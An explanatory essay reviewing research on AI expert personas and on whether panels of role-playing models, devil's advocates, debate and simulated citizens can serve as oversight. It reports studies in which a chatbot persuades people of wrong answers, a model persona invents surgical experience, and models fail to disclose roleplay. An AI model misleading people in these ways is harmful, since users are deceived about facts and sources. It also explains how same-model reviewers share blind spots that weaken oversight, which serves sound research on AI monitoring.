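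A friendly manner, like an authoritative one, can make people less wary. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), Indian community health workers answering questions with fairly clear answers accepted 90% of the incorrect advice from a chatbot that spoke like a friend, compared with 57% from a version that performed much like the neutral baseline.

Source labels may also affect how readers react to bad arguments. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), readers felt slightly less confident about comments that contained fallacies, but only when the comments had no label naming the source as a human, an AI or both. The direct test of whether labels changed the reaction to fallacies was not significant among readers who remembered their label, so the study is at most a hint that labels distract readers from the reasoning.

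People learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out that it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science and logic questions with a chatbot that had no expert persona and always argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded them 21% of the time when they saw the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time when they didn't. But people often want an expert for medical, legal and financial questions, where they may not learn for months, if ever, whether the advice was right.

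A direct test would present each wrong answer in a plain or an expert style, with or without an expert label, and count how many people accept it. It should also include correct answers, to show whether the persona helps people recognise good advice or just makes them accept more of everything.

### Putting words in a real person's mouth

An answer given in the persona of a named expert also implies that the expert would agree with it. If a model playing Warren Buffett recommends a share, a reader may conclude both that the share is good value and that Buffett would buy it. The second conclusion could be wrong even if the share turns out to be a good investment.

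No published experiment seems to have tested whether a famous name makes people trust or follow a model's answer more than a job title does. A famous name might raise trust because of the person's reputation, or lower it by making the pretence obvious. Imitations can be convincing, as ChatGPT's versions of *Question Time* guests were.

Readers also have fewer ways to catch this kind of error. They can check a physics claim in a textbook, but no source records what Feynman thought about a question nobody asked him. If the model also invents experience, as Llama 4 Scout did for its unnamed surgeon persona, the named person appears to have run experiments or made investments that never happened. That person can object only if they are alive and hear about the claim.

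The person who wrote the prompt knows that the speech is simulated. The risk grows when they paste a line into a report or post without the disclaimer from the top of the conversation, because the next reader sees what looks like a quotation from Buffett. Diep's results suggest that software should label every passage rather than rely on the model to do it, because the models often failed to disclose and disclosed even less often when the prompt mentioned roleplay.

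Users often don't need the model to impersonate an expert. For example, they can ask what Warren Buffett has written about valuing companies, request the source and check it. They can then ask the model to apply that method to a new company without writing as Buffett. The analysis then uses a documented method, and readers can tell that the words aren't Buffett's.

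## Can oversight rely on simulated perspectives?

Organisations usually have important work checked by someone who did not produce it. AI systems now write more code, research and advice than people can read, so organisations may want a model to do the checking in several roles, such as a security engineer, a lawyer and a sceptic. Simulated people could also stand in for the public. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) describes a hypothetical government agency that cannot afford to convene real citizens, so it shows 10,000 simulated ones the arguments about a new tax and measures how their opinions shift.

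Four kinds of scheme need quite different things from the simulated participants.

| Scheme | What happens | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of judges | Copies of a model score a piece of work in different roles | Members that make different errors |
| Devil's advocate | One agent must argue against a plan | Objections that are valid and that the plan's author missed |
| Simulated citizens or stakeholders | Agents built from profiles of people discuss a rule | The same opinions, and changes of opinion, as the people they represent |
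| AI safety via debate | Two agents argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner | A reward for exposing the other side's errors, and a judge who can recognise them |

### Panels of role-assigned judges

ChatEval (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early panel of AI judges with roles such as critic, psychologist and news author. The judges discussed two chatbots' answers to the same question and decided which was better. Running on ChatGPT, the panel agreed with human raters on 60.0% of 80 questions, compared with 53.8% for a single judge. When every judge on the panel had the same role description, the panel did no better than the single judge.

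The panel with identical roles also had several agents and a discussion, so extra text alone doesn't explain why the varied panel did better. But its lead over the single judge is only five questions, on a model from 2023, and could be luck.

It is fairer to compare a panel with one judge who gives as many verdicts as the panel has members. The fact-checking study by Pavlíček and colleagues made nearly this comparison, and its panel did no better than repeated readings by one judge. This result, along with evidence that even large panels of judges contain only two or three independent opinions, gives little reason to expect roles alone to improve oversight much.

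### How well one model judges safety research

A panel can only use the judgement its members have. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured that judgement in choosing between proposals for AI safety research, a task that some AI companies hope to automate.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time.

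The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other models all scored within the range expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even Fable 5 was barely above chance. It needed a lot of reasoning to reach 60%, and scored 48% at its lowest effort setting.

Baig and colleagues found two causes of error that a panel would probably share. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and its overall score implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. A vote among repeated verdicts lowers accuracy on questions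 that a model usually gets wrong, so adding personas to Fable 5 could lower its score on those 18 pairs. The study covered only single models, so nobody has tested this.

The 77% also measures agreement between people, which may differ from the proposals' actual quality. The researchers had 90 minutes for each batch of 15, or six minutes per proposal. One commenter on the *TASTE* post on the LessWrong forum objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

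The researchers' discussions show what a panel of people can add. In 17% of the disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. In another 23%, they had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise. Copies of one model might catch each other's misreadings, although a single copy might also catch its own by rereading. Because the copies all learned from the same training data, they are less likely than people to supply earlier work that another missed or a different expectation.

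Even discussion among people had mixed results. Their agreement with outside researchers rose from 59% to 68% on judgements the researchers made with strong confidence, but fell from 53% to 49% across all judgements.

### The devil's advocate

A single agent instructed to object takes less compute than a panel and guarantees some opposition. But it will object to good plans as well as bad ones, so an objection alone is no evidence that a plan is bad. Only the content of the objection can help the overseer, and someone has to check it.

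Models assigned the role of opponent can also miss errors or even agree with them, as one did in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Ji found that a better prompt for the sceptic only partly solved the problem.

### Why AI safety via debate is a different proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a more ambitious form of opposition in *AI safety via debate* (2018), meant to let people supervise systems that know more than they do. Two agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser by the same amount.

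"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person who asks two agents where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person, who judges the debate, does not have to think of the passport problem or its solution, because each agent has a reason to bring up whatever helps its case.

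Debate could also let a judge check a long argument. Suppose a conclusion rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for five levels. A full check would cover 100,000 claims at the bottom level. In a debate, the critic picks the weakest claim at each level and the other agent defends it, so the judge follows one path and needs to settle only the last claim.

Whether this rewards honesty depends on how often a lie fails. Suppose that two honest agents each win half the time. When one agent lies, its opponent finds the flaw with probability $f$, and the judge accepts the correction with probability $g$. If the lie otherwise succeeds, the liar wins with probability

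$$1 - fg$$

Honesty does better than lying only if $fg$ is greater than one half. If the opponent finds 90% of flaws but the judge accepts only half of the corrections, $fg$ is 0.45, which is too low.

This calculation doesn't involve personas, so it would hold even if both agents wrote in the same voice, or if a simulated Feynman were no better at physics than the plain model. The poor results of personas therefore don't refute debate. Studies of multi-agent debate are also weak evidence against it, because in most of them the agents cooperated on an answer and then voted, with no reward for exposing an error and no separate judge.

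Shared errors matter because they lower $f$. If both debaters run on the same model and have the same blind spot, the opponent finds fewer flaws. The judge may be an even greater weakness. In the fact-checking panel with an advocate and a challenger, the result depended largely on which model served as auditor.

Irving and colleagues tested the idea with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. With six pixels picked at random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two opposing programs chose the pixels, one of them arguing for the true digit, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. The programs could see the whole image, so they had information the judge lacked. The experiment doesn't show whether language-model debaters would help a human judge with a hard safety question.

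Giving two copies of a chatbot the roles of "proponent" and "opponent" reproduces the appearance of this scheme. But unless training has rewarded them for winning, the opponent has no particular incentive to find the flaw.

### Groups that agree too easily

Simulated citizens have to resemble real people, which researchers can test by replaying past human discussions. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replays discussions from online groups that had worked on the Wason card puzzle. A typical version shows four cards, such as E, K, 4 and 7, and a rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Players must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The right choice is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule.

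Shao replayed 100 groups with one agent per participant. Each agent started from the answer its participant gave before the discussion. All agents ran on the same DeepSeek model, in either ordinary chat or reasoning mode.

Comparing how often groups of agents and groups of people reached agreement was hard because a fifth of the human participants never posted. Between 24% and 57% of the human groups reached full agreement, depending on how Shao counted these silent members. The agents almost never stayed silent. In the 45 groups where every person spoke, 51.1% of the human groups agreed, compared with 85.2% of the chat groups and 95.6% of the reasoning groups. A second comparison, using only answers that people had submitted, gave nearly the same gaps of 34 and 44 points.

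Shao adopted both comparisons after seeing the data. The comparison planned in advance gave larger gaps, of 62 and 72 points, but part of those gaps came from the silent members.

Agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy. Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept the logic, to see whether the model was recalling the famous solution. The table covers all 100 groups and counts silent people's last recorded answers.

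| Groups | Agreed on the right answer (%) | Agreed on a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, original puzzle | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Chat mode, original | 54.0 | 32.0 |
| Reasoning mode, original | 84.0 | 12.0 |
| Chat mode, reworded | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| Reasoning mode, reworded | 24.7 | 74.0 |

When the reasoning groups were unanimous, they were right 88% of the time on the original puzzle and 25% of the time on the reworded one. An overseer who saw only the unanimous verdicts could not have told the two situations apart.

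Some of the agreement came from the discussion itself. Among chat agents, 31% of groups ended with identical answers when the agents could not see each other's messages, compared with 87% when they could. Agreement on the right answer rose from 26% to 55% of groups, and agreement on a wrong one rose from 5% to 32%. Reasoning agents agreed 91% of the time without seeing any messages, always on the right answer. After they read each other's messages, every group agreed, but 12% of the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

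Telling agents to stay true to their roles reduced agreement somewhat, but reminding them of their starting answer at every turn did not reduce it further. Whether agents agree too much or too little may also depend on the subject. In a very small replay of a classroom discussion about the ethics of AI in hiring, the agents held on to their opinions more stubbornly than the students did.

### Citizens whose opinions move the wrong way

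Wali and Tayyab tested whether models can simulate changes of opinion. At a 2019 event called America in One Room, 526 registered voters answered a survey before and after discussing topics such as immigration and health care. The researchers built a persona from each voter's demographic details and had models answer the survey in character, before and after reading balanced briefing material. GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions as each of the 526 personas. The other four models answered 20 questions, and three of those models used only 100 personas.

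No model matched the human pattern. The table shows the average change in answers, on a scale from 0 to 10, to five questions about supporters of the opposing party, such as whether "those people" know enough. A positive change generally means more hostility.

| Who answered | Change after the event or briefing |
|---|---|
| The real voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
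| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

An agency that relied on GPT-5.1 would conclude that balanced information makes voters more hostile to each other. If it relied on Gemini instead, it would expect a benefit more than six times as large as the real one.

A control experiment by Wali and Tayyab raises doubts about what these changes mean. When they replaced the political briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, over three times the change in the real voters.

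The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since the voters also talked in small groups and questioned experts. GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction to the voters on 12 of the 47 policy questions, compared with four of the five questions about opponents. Letting agents discuss the questions reduced GPT-5.1's reversals but made Gemini exaggerate even more.

### The nuclear reactor poll

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information about each person would help. They used the case of a 2017 South Korean citizen panel that considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each of six models, they built 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents, including their occupation and party. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated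 in groups of six. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

| Panel | At the start | After the information | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real citizens | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |
| Range across all six models | 28.7 to 89.0 | 34.0 to 63.3 | 30.6 to 49.1 |

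The real panel favoured resuming construction, but all six simulated panels ended up opposing it. All six models correctly stated the real panel's recommendation when the researchers asked them directly, so a lack of information about the outcome doesn't explain the difference. However, the simulated debates were much less extensive than the real three-day session, which had expert presentations and moderators.

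In the debates, the agents answered each other's points and often changed sides, but the outcomes were nearly the same when each agent wrote alone and saw only its own earlier remarks. In the reactor poll, the results with and without interaction differed by at most nine percentage points.

Jang and colleagues also gave agents one argument against their current position and varied its supposed source. Agents were less likely to change sides when the argument came from another participant than when it had no source. When the researchers presented it as something the agent had said earlier, between 81% and 93% changed sides. An agent that changes its mind during a discussion may therefore be influenced more by its own previous text than by the other participants' reasons.

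Personas also misrepresented groups before any discussion began. GPT-6-sol answered eight policy questions as 640 Korean personas, and its answers differed from those of the matching groups in national surveys by an average of 29 points. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one group favouring a policy more than another, the personas got the direction right in 49 and reversed it in 51. A regulator who asked these personas whether older people would object to a rule more than younger people would get an answer about as reliable as chance.

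### Realistic transcripts

People cannot easily spot such failures by reading a transcript. Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, trained models on records of an appeals court in Washington, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand. The models then simulated new meetings. Raters who saw excerpts of four turns picked out the simulated ones only 44.5% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. (The main text of the paper gives 45.5%.)

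Four turns are far too few to judge whether the meeting went as a real one would, though they are enough to judge whether the speakers sound like councillors. Other results in the same study were weaker. A classifier trained to recognise the real speakers matched simulated remarks to the intended speaker at most a third of the time on average. In the main tests, even the best model attempted a vote on only about 55% of the items that called for one. Telling the models the simulated time raised this rate in some cases, but Merrill and Srivastava did not test whether simulated boards reached the same decisions as real ones.

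### Objections for people to check

A simulated panel could still be useful if people treat its output as a list of points to investigate. In the debates that Jang and colleagues ran, agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. The researchers suggest using such debates to bring out arguments, though they did not test whether real citizens would make these arguments.

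A persona can help a team find problems to check even if it doesn't represent anyone. If a simulated user with a motor disability complains that an online benefits form logs people out too quickly, the team can check by timing the form. But the team needs to hear from real users before reporting that disabled users object to the form, or assuming that nobody would object to another page because the simulated panel didn't.

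The panel's procedure should protect unusual objections. Shao's chat agents agreed far more after reading each other's messages, so it makes sense to collect each persona's objections separately. It also makes sense to skip the vote, which could discard a correct minority view.

Bad objections do harm too, because they take time to check and may be persuasive. Like the chatbot that argued for wrong answers in Jones and colleagues' experiment, a devil's advocate could talk a reviewer out of a sound plan. Reviewers should therefore check each objection against the documents or the facts, regardless of how well the agent argues it.

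The personas may be unnecessary even here. A team can test this by spending the same amount on the personas and on a plain request for twenty ways the plan could fail, then comparing how many valid new objections each produces per hour of checking.

### When a panel counts as independent review

A second reviewer is valuable for catching what the first one missed. For two reviewers, A and B, the chance that a fault gets past both is

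$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A misses})$$

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of serious faults. If their errors are independent, 4% of faults get past both. But if the second reviewer is the same model in another role, and catches only a fifth of the faults the first missed instead of four fifths, 16% get past both, although the report on the work still lists two approvals.

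The same reasoning applies when a model reviews its own work. The faults that reach a reviewer are mostly ones the author failed to notice, so a model that wrote the code and then reviews it as a "security engineer" may well miss them too.

A scheme that claims to provide independent review should therefore produce the following evidence.

1. Results on work with known faults, mixed with sound work. The faults should include mistakes that the model makes in its own work, because a panel may catch artificial ones more easily. The results should show how many faults got past every member and how often the panel rejected sound work, since a panel that rejects everything also catches every fault. Small tests can't support strong claims. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such faults get past the panel, it would have to catch about 300 in a row.
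2. A comparison with one judge without a role, who gives as many verdicts at the same cost. If the judge does as well, the scheme is repeated review by one model, which may be worth having under that name.
3. A version in which the members can't read each other's remarks. Without it, nobody can tell whether the discussion improved the verdicts or only made them more alike.
4. The share of unanimous verdicts that were wrong, measured again after changing the wording of the cases and the order of the options. Shao's reworded puzzle and the order effects in *TASTE* show how much these can matter.
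5. A comparison with real people, if the personas represent people. Wali and Tayyab recommend running a small real poll first, giving matched personas the same briefing, and rejecting any model whose opinions move in the wrong direction on questions about group identity. Shao adds that researchers should fix the comparison in advance, treat silent members alike in both groups, and test subjects with and without a correct answer.
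6. For a debate, the judge's accuracy with and without the debaters' arguments, including cases where the more skilful debater defends the wrong answer.
7. The exact model, prompts and settings, with new tests whenever any of them changes. Companies can update a hosted model without changing its name, and the five models in the America in One Room study failed in several different ways.

Passing these tests would justify relying on a panel only for the kind of work tested. A panel that reliably finds faults in payment software may still be poor at judging safety research, where even the researchers who set the standard agreed with each other only about three quarters of the time.
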